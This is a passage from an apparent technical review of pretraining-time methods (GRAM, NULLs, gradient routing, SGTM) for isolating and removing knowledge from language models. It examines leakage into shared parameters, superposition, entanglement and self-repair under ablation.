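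The modules' capacity also changed with model size. The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, which predates GRAM, notes that routing works only if the designated parameters have room for the knowledge. If they are too small, training will store some of it elsewhere. Roland and colleagues gave each module about a tenth of the MLP's width at every size, but embeddings take up much of a small model's capacity, so a module had 0.6 million parameters in the smallest model and 351 million in the largest. Per token of text in its field, a module's capacity rose from 0.25 parameters to 1.4. Most of this increase came in models below 400 million parameters, so modules that were too small could partly explain the larger gaps in the smallest models.

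The results may also depend on the training settings, because the team tuned the learning rate and batch size on baseline models of 50 to 400 million parameters and extrapolated to the larger sizes. Roland and colleagues reported in a conference abstract that an earlier version of the method, tested on models of up to 2 billion parameters, preserved capabilities better than LoRA. In the final paper, which uses an improved data mixture for LoRA, the two methods perform about equally when all labels are present. If better tuning can change how two methods rank, it can also change the 0.02 gap between GRAM and filtering.

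The series also covers only training runs of about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often use much more text, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. In a longer run, the core would learn from target text more often, but the modules would also have more time to absorb it. Model size and training length increase together here, as they did in the bilingual models, so the series can't separate their effects.

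Roland and colleagues also did not fine-tune the models to follow instructions, a step every commercial chatbot goes through. They don't know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation between core and modules. They measured only how well the models predict text, and it is unknown how a gap of 0.03 in compute ratio relates to the help a user could get with a real task.

### Knowledge that a model could work out again

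When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues posted the work on a discussion forum, a commenter asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can keep learning after deployment and work out missing knowledge themselves. Someone pointed out in reply that the same question applies to data filtering, then considered a user who pastes a large amount of virology into the prompt so that a capable model can derive dangerous instructions from it. A developer who runs the model on its own servers could monitor the prompt and intervene, and the user would have to supply and process millions of tokens that an unfiltered model wouldn't need.

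The reply works for models that users can reach only through a developer's servers. It is weaker for models whose parameters are public, because nobody monitors what people do with them. Roland and colleagues name such releases as a possible use of GRAM. The remaining protection for a public model is the effort of supplying and processing the missing material. Leakage therefore matters more for these models, since any knowledge left in the core reduces how much a user has to supply.

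Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it had not applied GRAM to any of its production models and was not sure it ever would.

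## Removing single Wikipedia articles: leakage over the course of training

SGTM masks the updates from labelled target data to nearly all shared parameters, and GRAM lets such data update its core only part of the time. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a design called NULLs that masks no gradients, so every document trains the shared parameters. The designated parameters hold a document's particular facts only because other training disturbs them less. This separation has to develop during training, so NULLs is well suited to studying the effects of training length, which the bilingual and GRAM experiments can't separate from the effects of model size.

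### A backbone and a pool of sinks

NULLs changes only the MLPs. In each block of the 1-billion-parameter model, 500 hidden units are always on and form the backbone. Another 8,000 units, called sinks, are on only for some documents. The developer divides the training text into sources, the pieces they might later have to remove. In the main experiment, each of Wikipedia's roughly six million articles is a source.

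An article's title seeds a random number generator that picks 100 of the 8,000 sinks. While the model trains on the article, those 100 sinks and the backbone are on, and the other sinks are set to zero. Ordinary backpropagation then updates the parameters that were on. The attention layers and embeddings have no sinks, so every article updates them, and they also count as shared parameters.

Each sink serves about 1.25% of the articles, or 75,000. Two random articles share just over one sink on average.

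A developer can remove an article by never switching on its sinks or by permanently setting them to zero. Ghosal and colleagues test the first method. They compare the model with an article's own sinks on ("sink on") and with the sinks of the most similar other article on instead ("sink off"). The first method suits a model that runs on the developer's servers. If the parameters were public, anyone could switch the sinks back on, so the developer would have to set them to zero, and every other article would also lose about one of its 100 sinks.

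The design comes from *Memorization Sinks*, the same team's earlier method, but the team tested that method by removing all the sinks together. Its project page lists the removal of chosen texts as future work.

### How the sinks could come to hold a fact

Suppose one article states where a certain flu strain was first isolated, and no other article does. Ghosal and colleagues' explanation of what happens to this fact has four steps:

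1. The model reads the article. The backbone and the article's sinks are both on, so both learn some of the fact.
2. The model reads other articles. All of them update the backbone, but only about one in 80 updates any given sink. The backbone therefore loses more of the fact to interference.
3. The article comes round again. Its sinks already predict much of the fact, so the error is small and the backbone relearns little.
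4. The cycle repeats until the sinks predict the fact almost alone, and the backbone's copy decays.

The third step works like absorption, except that nobody had to label the article as target data.

A schematic model makes the dynamic easier to follow. Its numbers are invented for illustration and come from no experiment. Let b be what the backbone contributes to predicting the fact and s what the sinks contribute. The prediction is b + s and the target is 1. At each exposure, both move by half the error:

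e = 1 − b − s

b ← b + 0.5e, s ← s + 0.5e

Between exposures, training on other text erases 50% of b and 5% of s. Both start at zero and rise to 0.5 at the first exposure, then fall to 0.25 in the backbone (b) and 0.475 in the sinks (s).

| Exposures, each followed by decay | Backbone (b) | Sinks (s) | Backbone's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.475 | 34% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 25% |
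| 4 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 15% |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 9% |
| Long run | 0.05 | 0.86 | 5% |

More exposures reduce the leak, but only to a floor that depends on the two rates of decay, because the backbone relearns a little of the article each time it appears. The leak goes to zero only if the article stops appearing and training continues, since b then keeps halving and nothing restores it. The leak is largest for an article that appears only once, at the very end of training, because nothing has had time to decay and half of the fact is in the backbone.

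The same arithmetic shows why common knowledge should stay in the backbone. If ten articles state a fact at evenly spaced times, the backbone is trained on that fact ten times as often as any one article's sinks are, and loses only about 7% of it between exposures. The backbone's long-run share of the fact is then 42%, rising to 88% with a hundred such articles.

Separation is slower when other text overwrites less of what was learned. If interference were ten times weaker, erasing 5% of b and 0.5% of s, the backbone's share would still eventually fall to 9%. But after seven exposures it would be 43%, hardly better than with no separation.

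### Unique, inferred and shared facts

Ghosal and colleagues trained the Wikipedia model for seven epochs, meaning seven passes over the text, or about 32 billion tokens in all. They turned sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions, and had GPT-5 write plausible wrong answers. They score a model by its truth ratio:

truth ratio = P(right answer)^(1/length) / average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length)

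P is the probability the model gives to an answer, and the exponent keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. If the ratio is above 1, the right answer scores higher than the wrong ones, and the team counts the fact as known.

The proper comparison is with a model retrained without the article, which is the filtered model of the earlier sections applied to a single document. The team sorts facts into three groups:

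- **Shared facts** appear in several articles.
- **Unique facts** appear in one article, and the retrained model gets them wrong.
- **Inferred facts** also appear in one article, but the retrained model gets them right anyway, from general knowledge or from a similar article.

The place where the flu strain was isolated would probably be a unique fact. The strain's ability to infect the airways would be an inferred fact, since most flu strains do this. The binding of influenza to sialic acid would be a shared fact, because articles on influenza, sialic acid and how viruses enter cells could all mention it.

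Turning off the article's sinks sharply lowered the truth ratio on unique facts, to about the level of the retrained model. The ratio on inferred and shared facts hardly changed, again in line with the retrained model. Without the retrained model for comparison, the surviving inferred facts would have looked like leakage.

NULLs scored about the same as the retrained model on the unique facts, and the way the team picked those facts makes the match more convincing. They are questions on which the retrained model did badly, in some cases through bad luck, so a different model with no leakage would tend to do slightly better on them.

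The test may also miss a weak trace in the backbone, because the truth ratio measures whether the model prefers the right answer. Ghosal and colleagues also did not fine-tune on the Wikipedia articles, and in GRAM's mid-sized models, fine-tuning revealed most of the leak.

Two gradient-based unlearning methods, applied to an ordinary model, damaged facts from similar articles about as fast as they removed facts from the target article. NULLs avoids this. Its average accuracy on four general benchmarks was 0.560, compared with 0.555 for an ordinary model with the same number of parameters.

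Keeping shared facts is right when a publisher asks for one article to be removed. For a developer who wants to remove virology, it would be leakage, because the subject's most important facts appear in many articles. The developer would have to treat all virology texts as one source, so that the same sinks are on for each of them. NULLs allows this, but the developer has to decide before training, and Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle requests that don't match a source.

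### Relearning Harry Potter

To test a larger source, the team trained another 1-billion-parameter model on 3.8 billion tokens of web text plus the seven Harry Potter books. A clustering program sorted the web text into 5,000 groups of similar documents, each with its own sinks, and the books formed one more group. The comparison model was the same size but was trained on the web text alone.

With the books' sinks off, the model matched the comparison model in its loss on the books' text and its truth ratio on 200 questions about them. The team then used an automated search to look for prompts that would make the model reproduce passages, and the two models were about equally resistant.

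The relearning test is the most informative about leakage. The team fine-tuned each model on part of the books and measured the loss on the rest. One was an ordinary model that had unlearned the books through NPO, a method that trains a finished model to give the unwanted text a low probability. Fewer than 10 steps of fine-tuning undid its unlearning. The NULLs model with its sinks off relearned at nearly the same rate as the model that had never seen the books, so there was no sign of a latent copy in the backbone.

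This is better evidence of clean removal than SGTM's Wikipedia experiment provides, where the ablated model relearned biology quickly at first. But the books are easier to remove because their names and invented words hardly occur in the other clusters, much as Spanish words hardly occur in English stories.

### Does more overlap cause more leakage?

If interference drives the separation, exposing the sinks to more of it should increase leakage. Ghosal and colleagues tested this on a quarter of Wikipedia by shrinking the pool of sinks while keeping the number of sinks per article constant, so each sink served more articles. The full model then retained less about individual articles. With the sinks off, its truth ratio rose slightly further above the retrained model's, which the team interprets as slight leakage into the shared parameters.

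Both changes fit the schematic model. If other text erased 10% of s instead of 5%, the backbone's long-run share would double to 10%. But the measured gap stayed small at every pool size.

The team also varied the number of sinks per article from 50 to 250 while keeping the overlap constant. The mean truth ratio rose from about 1 to about 5.8 with the sinks on, but showed no consistent trend with them off. This bears on the concern that GRAM's modules were too small in the smallest models, which pushed knowledge into the core. In NULLs, when a source had too few sinks, its facts seem to have gone unlearned rather than being pushed into the backbone.

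These experiments support the account indirectly, by changing the amount of interference and examining finished models. The explanation depends on the backbone's copy of an article decaying, which Ghosal and colleagues infer because they don't track the backbone's knowledge from epoch to epoch. All their models have 1 billion parameters.

### What Memorization Sinks measured during training

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) contains the only direct measurement of this decay. The team trained a model of 344 million parameters on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. In each MLP, 70% of the hidden units were shared, and each story switched on 30% of the rest. An ordinary model brought its loss on the repeated stories almost to zero. With the sinks removed, the loss on those stories was about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorised them, so the shared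 units still held a good deal of the stories.

Late in training, the loss on the repeated stories with the sinks removed began to rise. The team suggests that the shared units memorised some of the text early on and that further training reversed this, as the account predicts.

The rise could also have occurred because shared units learned, as in SGTM, to respond to the designated units' signals. Part of the memory would then still be in the shared units. Fine-tuning could distinguish between these explanations, but the team left tests of adversarial extraction to future work.

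There is little evidence on how the number of repetitions affects leakage. In larger runs, the team mixed 5,000 stories into web text and trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The benefit was larger when they repeated the stories 20 times. But an ordinary model also memorises more with more repetition, so there was more for the sinks to take over, and the result doesn't show that the shared units held less.

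The team also varied model size in the small story setting. Larger models had a better balance between removing memories and keeping general ability, because their general ability suffered less. The loss on repeated stories was comparably high at all sizes, so there is no clear sign that leakage changed with size.

Errors in assigning sinks mattered more. The team sometimes gave a repeated story the wrong identifier, which switched on different sinks. The method tolerated this in up to 10% of cases, but at 50% it isolated the stories much less well.

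### What the theory predicts about longer training

*Memorization Sinks* also includes a theorem for a simplified MLP. It puts an upper limit on how much the shared units can raise the score of the correct next word in a repeated text:

shared ≤ γk(1 − c) − γ(N − k)εc

Here N is the number of training steps, k is the number of steps on the repeated text, and γ is the step size. ε is the smallest similarity between the units' activity on the repeated text and on any other text, and c is a lower bound on the probability the model assigns to any word. The first term is how much the repetitions can add, and the second is how much other text takes away.

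Training for longer lowers this limit if the developer adds new text and the repeated text doesn't come back, because N grows while k stays fixed. If the developer instead makes more passes over the same data, k and N grow together and both terms grow in proportion, so the theorem gives no reason to expect less leakage. The theorem doesn't include the shrinking error that makes extra passes helpful in the schematic model.

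The team trained a model with gradient masks like those of Cloud and colleagues, so that repeated stories updated only designated units and all other stories updated only the remaining units. As training went on, removing the designated units hurt the model's predictions of new stories more and more, because the remaining units had learned alongside the designated ones and come to depend on them.

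A second theorem gives a lower bound on this damage in a linear network, proportional to Nγ(1 − γ)^N, where N now counts the steps since the designated units last changed. The team concludes that the dependence grows with training, but the formula supports this only for about the first 1/γ steps, after which the bound shrinks. Such damage could hide a leak in a long run. SGTM counters it by training on labelled retain data with the designated parameters set to zero, and NULLs by leaving each sink off for almost 99% of articles.

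### How much does other text overwrite?

Ordinary models provide evidence on whether shared parameters forget at the rate the account needs. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, whose checkpoints and training data are public. At each checkpoint they simulated a training step and calculated how much the update from other text would raise or lower the loss on a given passage.

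Other text pushed up the loss on memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, from early in training until the end. The effect was close to zero for memorised passages with five or fewer occurrences. It was also near zero for rare passages that the models hadn't memorised, which suggests that the rare memorised passages didn't survive only because nothing happened to overwrite them.

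This is a problem for the interference account when target text is rare. If other training doesn't interfere with the backbone's copy of a rare text, that copy won't decay, and the sinks have no advantage. Each Wikipedia article appeared seven times in the NULLs run, just above Eichin and colleagues' dividing line. The success of NULLs on those articles may not carry over to a paper that appears only once in training.

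Forgetting also became weaker as the Pythia models grew. In the schematic model, weaker interference means slower separation, so a larger model might need more repetitions to clear its backbone. That depends on how interference in the sinks changes with size, which can't be measured in Pythia because it has no sinks. The analysis concerns passages that a model can recite word for word, with only 32 in each group. It also leaves out the optimiser's running average of past gradients.

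Eichin and colleagues found that memorisation depends partly on components outside the MLPs. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, they could stop the recitation of memorised text by disabling a single attention head. That head may only help to retrieve memories stored elsewhere. But if it stores some itself, switching off sinks in NULLs won't remove them, because NULLs shares all its attention heads between sources.

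*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) gives better support for decay. The team inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training text of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, in up to 256 copies each. The models memorized a text less well when the same number of copies was spread through 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. In six other models, the team inserted the texts only during certain phases of training, and the models could forget texts that didn't appear again. Target text near the end of a run therefore poses a particular risk of leakage into the backbone, as in the schematic model.

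Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, show the benefit of protecting parameters from interference on much more text. They sorted web documents into nested clusters and gave each cluster its own small block of parameters. A block at the finest level trains on only one in 65,536 documents on average. Adding such memories, equal to about 10% of the model's size, to a 1.4-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on the atomic numbers of the least-mentioned elements from 17% to 83%. This shows that protected parameters can hold rare facts well, but not what the shared parameters had learned of the same facts. Pouransari and colleagues describe their results on blocking memories as preliminary.

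### Long training on fresh text

Nobody appears to have measured leakage in single-epoch training far beyond the compute-optimal amount of data (about 20 tokens per parameter). The experiments with sinks used either little text or many repetitions.

| Experiment | Parameters | Training tokens | Share of the compute-optimal amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memorization Sinks*, children's stories | 344 million | 16 million | 0.2% |
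| *Memorization Sinks*, web text and stories | 360 million | 1 billion | 14% |
| *Memorization Sinks*, web text and stories | 1.7 billion | 2 billion | 6% |
| NULLs, Harry Potter | 1 billion | 3.8 billion | 19% |
| NULLs, Wikipedia | 1 billion | 32 billion | 160% |

Only the Wikipedia run exceeded the compute-optimal amount of training data, by repeating the same 4.6 billion tokens seven times. The smaller Hubble models were trained on up to about 22 times the compute-optimal amount, mostly fresh text, but they are ordinary models with nothing to ablate.

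A single pass could produce either more or less leakage than seven. It could produce more because each article would get only one exposure, so its sinks could not take over on later readings. It could produce less because a long run has far more unrelated text to overwrite the backbone's copy. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models trained for about one epoch keep few detectable traces of most individual passages. If so, there may be little verbatim text for the backbone to leak. Facts, however, recur in new words across many documents. A virology fact can have hundreds of exposures in a single epoch, and whether they train the same sinks depends on how the developer drew the boundaries between sources.

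## Superposition: biology and other knowledge in models separated to different degrees

Nearly all the methods described so far reserve neurons, attention heads or modules for a subject, but not directions in the residual stream. Different subjects can still overlap there because of superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Wider models should have less overlap, which is the main theoretical reason to expect leakage to fall with size.

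### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in very small networks. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text is about influenza". The input x lists the values of n features, most of which are zero. The network compresses them into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild them:

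h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i, b is a bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the error Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. If the directions of two features overlap, the presence of one changes the reconstruction of the other, an effect Elhage and colleagues call interference.

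The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose one feature stands for influenza and the other for baroque music, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. When only influenza is present with value 1, h is 1 and WᵀWx is (1, −1). The ReLU sets the −1 to 0, so the reconstruction is perfect. When both are present with value 1, they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of texts, both occur in one text in 10,000. Sharing a dimension therefore causes little error when features are sparse, meaning rarely present.

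A network benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions only if it has the ReLU, and how many it then stores depends on sparsity, which is how often the features are absent. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far such results apply to real networks.

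### Why separate neurons can share directions

The hidden units of an MLP are natural places to divide a network, because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. The residual stream has no such natural parts. Leaving normalisation aside, one could rotate every vector in the stream and adjust the matrices that write to it and read from it without changing the predictions, so a feature can lie along any direction.

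A unit designated for biology writes to the residual stream through its row of W₂, which can point in any direction. SGTM's masks control which parameters learn from an article, but they don't prevent this row from pointing in directions that shared units use for chemistry or history. Ablation deletes the unit and its row, but shared units can still write along the same direction, and later blocks can still read from it.

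The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the directions of features. The directions must overlap, but a decoder must still be able to recover each feature. The survey uses directions because a neuron can respond to two subjects without superposition, if the features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons.

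When two sparse features share one dimension, a linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a decoder with a ReLU can recover almost all of it. A linear test for leaked virology could therefore miss knowledge that the network's nonlinear layers can use.

### How overlap changes with width

We can estimate how much two unrelated features overlap by treating them as random directions in m dimensions. If we choose coordinates so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the second direction's unit vector. The squares of that vector's m coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same expected value, so the expected squared cosine is 1/m.

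| Model | Width of residual stream | Expected squared cosine | Typical size of cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual, 8 million parameters | 128 | 0.0078 | 0.088 |
| Bilingual, 64 million parameters | 512 | 0.0020 | 0.044 |
| Wikipedia, 254 million parameters | 1,024 | 0.0010 | 0.031 |

Between the smallest and the largest bilingual model, the expected squared overlap falls fourfold.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found the same pattern in four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model's output layer has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as about 1/m^0.91, close to the 1/m that their toy networks predict when every feature is stored. But these vectors represent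 single tokens rather than whole subjects, and they come from only one layer.

Smaller overlaps don't necessarily reduce leakage, because a wider model also has more shared units that can learn. As a schematic example, suppose an unlabelled article produces a virology feature in a stream of width m, and each shared unit in the next MLP responds in proportion to the cosine c between that feature and the direction the unit reads. A plain gradient step changes the unit's row of W₂ in proportion to its activity, and so to c. When the feature appears again, the unit's activity is again proportional to c, so what it learned affects the prediction in proportion to c². The average of c² is 1/m per unit, so the total over the block's 4m units is 4m × 1/m = 4 at any width.

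The nonlinearity could restore the advantage of a wider stream by filtering out weak responses. If a unit responds only when c is above 0.1, about 13% of units respond at width 128 and about 1.2% at width 512, and the total falls from about 1.5 to 0.3. The threshold is illustrative, so the calculation shows only that the effect of width depends on how effectively trained networks filter interference.

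### Larger models store more features

The argument so far assumes that the number of stored features stays the same. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) varied the width m of toy networks with 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 were present at a time on average. Narrow networks failed to store many features. Wider ones stored more, until at a critical width they stored all of them. This critical width grows roughly as E·log(n/E), where E is the average number of features present and n is the total number. The loss fell as 1/m only above the critical width.

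Guo and colleagues treat the interference on a stored feature as random noise with variance

Eᵣ · v² · (r − m) / (m(r − 1))

Here r is the number of stored features, Eᵣ is how many of them are present in the input, and v² is the average square of their values. Since Eᵣ grows in proportion to r, the variance is roughly proportional to r/m − 1. In the trained networks, r/m peaked around the critical width. Below that width, a wider network has more interference on each stored feature, because the number of stored features grows faster than the width.

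Rare subjects such as virology may be slow to benefit from extra width. When Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others, the networks stored the common ones first and gave them more room. Liu and colleagues also found larger overlaps among rarer features. In their toy networks of width m, roughly the m²/2 most common features had squared overlaps near 1/m. That is 8,192 features at width 128 and 131,072 at width 512, compared with 50,257 entries in the bilingual models' vocabulary. If the same limit applies to those models, many tokens must overlap more than this in the smallest model but not in the largest, although children's stories use only part of the vocabulary.

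Leakage might therefore rise with model size before it falls. A small model may have no separate feature for the fact that influenza binds to sialic acid, so there is little to leak. A mid-sized model might store the fact in directions crowded with other features, and only a large model might have enough room to separate it from them. GRAM's gap after elicitation grew up to 400 million parameters and then shrank. This is weak support, because the fine-tuning may have hidden a gap in the smallest models.

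Adding parameters doesn't always add width, either. Liu and colleagues observe that developers seem to have gone from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters mainly by adding blocks. Extra blocks let a model do more computation but don't add dimensions to the residual stream.

### Related subjects overlap for a reason

Random directions are a reasonable model for influenza and baroque music, but not for influenza and airway cells, which often occur in the same text. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks stored such correlated features at right angles when there was room, and side by side when there wasn't. With even less room, the networks merged them into one feature. Extra width could therefore separate two related subjects that a small model treats as one.

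But overlap between related features can also be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Words that tend to occur together ended up with overlapping directions. For example, the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better from the whole passage than from that word alone.

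At a width of 200, the words formed clusters by meaning. These clusters weakened at 800, but came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. Some groups of words also separated at smaller widths than others. The months became nearly independent of one another before the Roman numerals did. If subjects in language models behave similarly, a width that separates Spanish from English may not separate virology from cell biology.

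*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) observes that researchers have mostly attributed unintended effects between features to random superposition and seldom looked for patterns in these effects. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that language models align related features to encode how they are related, rather than keeping important features at right angles. Its evidence comes from a fairly small set of features with human ratings.

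If this is right, some of the overlap between virology and harmless biology will remain at any width, and it could matter more than all the random overlaps combined. In the schematic calculation above, a shared unit whose input direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the virology feature adds 0.25 to the total. At width 512, 128 unrelated units together add the same amount on average. One plausible example is a shared unit that responds to molecules on the surface of airway cells, which would be active whenever a text describes how influenza enters a cell.

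### Six models with different degrees of separation

Wybitul and colleagues tested whether separating subjects inside a model makes one of them easier to remove. They trained six models with the same design as Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model, again with biology as the target domain. The models used SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of their training steps and ordinary training before that. They didn't mix the two at random because they expected that absorption would then separate the subjects strongly even at low percentages of SGTM.

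To measure separation, they ran 1,024 test passages through each model, averaged the final layer's vectors over each passage, and scaled the result to length 1. Each passage thus becomes a point, and each subject a cloud of points. Their Variance Entanglement Score comes from Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*:

VES = (s_R² + s_F²) / (½(|μ_R − μ|² + |μ_F − μ|²))

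R is the retain data and F is the target data. For each set, s² is the average squared distance of its points from their mean. The two means are μ_R and μ_F, and μ is the mean of all the points together. A lower score indicates better separation. If the two sets have equally many points, s² is 1 for both, and their means are a distance d apart, then each mean is d/2 from μ and the score is 8/d², so doubling d reduces the score to a quarter.

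The score depends only on means and spreads, so it can't distinguish clouds that share a mean but extend in different directions. Wybitul and colleagues added two measures that compare the whole clouds (maximum mean discrepancy and the sliced Wasserstein distance). By all three measures, biology moved further from the retain articles as the share of SGTM steps rose, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. Biology also moved away from medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, but about two thirds as far.

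The team then applied three unlearning methods to each finished model, without deleting the designated parameters or using any information about where they were:

- **Weighted gradient ascent (WGA)** raises the loss on biology text, especially on words the model predicts confidently, while training on retain text to keep that loss low.
- **Weight divergence regularisation (WDR)** trains on retain text while pushing the parameters away from their original values.
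- **RMU** pushes the model's internal response to biology text in a random direction and holds its response to retain text steady.

Once each model's biology loss had risen by 0.4, Wybitul and colleagues measured how much its loss on other text had risen. The table shows that rise in the ordinary model divided by the rise in the most separated models.

| Method | Damage ratio on retain text | Damage ratio on neighbouring subjects |
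|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 | about 4 |
| WDR | about 1.3, with overlapping margins of error | same direction, with overlapping margins of error |
| RMU | about 4 | no clear trend |

The ratio of 4 for RMU compares very small amounts of damage, since RMU hardly affected retain text in any model. The model with 20% SGTM steps also did about as well under RMU as the most separated models, although its entanglement was much higher. The team repeated each unlearning run with five random seeds but trained only one model at each percentage, so chance differences between the trained models could explain some of the pattern.

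Harmless subjects close to biology are the hardest to protect, and none of the three methods trained on them. Su (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, found a similar pattern in other unlearning experiments. The damage was greatest for text closest in meaning to the removed text and decreased as the meaning grew more distant, but it still extended to other subjects.

### Was entanglement the cause?

Earlier research compared different data in the same model. Zhao and colleagues chose sets of 3,000 images for image classifiers to forget, and every unlearning method they tested did worse when the set was more entangled with the remaining images. But they selected the images by their distance from the centre of all the data, so the sets may also have differed in how typical their images were. Wybitul and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same and changing only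 the model.

Wybitul and colleagues conclude that entanglement is one cause of the damage that unlearning does to other knowledge. The WGA results support this best, because models with up to 40% SGTM steps and models with 60% or more form two distinct groups, both in how separated their knowledge is and in how much unlearning damages their other knowledge. However, they acknowledge that SGTM may also change other properties of a model.

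Location is the most obvious of these, since SGTM concentrates biology in a few parameters that the rest of the model mostly works without. An unlearning method that mainly damaged those parameters would remove much of the biology and do little harm elsewhere, even if the directions in the residual stream overlapped as much as before. Gradient ascent might act mostly on those parameters without being restricted to them, much as Spanish text produced its largest relative gradients in the parameters reserved for Spanish.

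The models probably also contained different amounts of biology knowledge before ablation, since full masking already leaves a model poor at biology. A loss increase of 0.4 from a higher starting loss may not mean that ablation removed the same amount of knowledge.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that SGTM makes later unlearning less harmful, but weaker evidence that it does so by reducing entanglement. A stricter test would train two models with the same designated parameters and the same starting loss on biology, but penalise overlap between biology and other subjects in only one of them.

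### From entanglement to leakage

Because Wybitul and colleagues didn't ablate their models, the entanglement scores include what the designated parameters write to the stream. A strong signal from the designated units could move the biology passages away from the others and lower the entanglement score, even if the shared parameters held as much biology as before. Measuring separation again with the designated parameters set to zero would show whether the shared parameters had changed. The six models have the same width and number of parameters, so comparing them can't show how separation or leakage changes with size.

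Low entanglement doesn't imply low leakage. An ordinary model could give virology its own directions, far from those of other subjects, and still store all of it in shared parameters. Leakage can also be low when entanglement is high, because any features that virology shares with harmless biology are in a filtered model too and don't count as leakage.

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that entanglement helps predict which knowledge survives unlearning, but that the relationship reversed between two unlearning methods. Routing followed by ablation works differently from both, so neither result shows which direction to expect. The four bilingual models would be good for testing this, because their leakage ratios are already known to fall with size. After ablation, researchers could measure how much Spanish and English still overlap in the shared parameters at each width and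 check whether the overlap falls along with the leakage.

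## Duplicate copies: what ablation and fine-tuning reveal

A model could give virology its own directions in the residual stream and still store some virology knowledge twice, once in the designated parameters and once in the shared ones. Ablating the designated parameters would delete only one copy. Researchers can look for the other by measuring how much ability survives ablation, or how fast the lost ability returns when they fine-tune the ablated model, but both methods can give false positives.

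### Self-repair in ordinary models

Models trained without routing often compensate for missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways, using logits, the scores that a model converts into word probabilities. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred word. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let later layers respond.

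For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because ablation also disrupts whatever later layers build on the missing output. When the team ablated attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred word, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, which earlier researchers had suspected of causing this kind of compensation.

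In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on general training text. If a head adds 0.5 to a logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the model predicted a token better without the head. They found self-repair in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models of several sizes, but report no trend with size.

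Some of this repair is a side effect of normalisation. Before the output layer, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the division makes everything left in it slightly larger. If this increase is 2% and the right word leads a rival by 10 logits, the lead grows by 0.2 logits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

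Neurons that oppose a head can also make the model appear to repair itself. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The model seems to have repaired 70% of the damage, although nothing has taken over the head's function.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works this way. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The team changed the signal from these neurons in steps and measured what later components contributed:

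E(λ) = own + γλ

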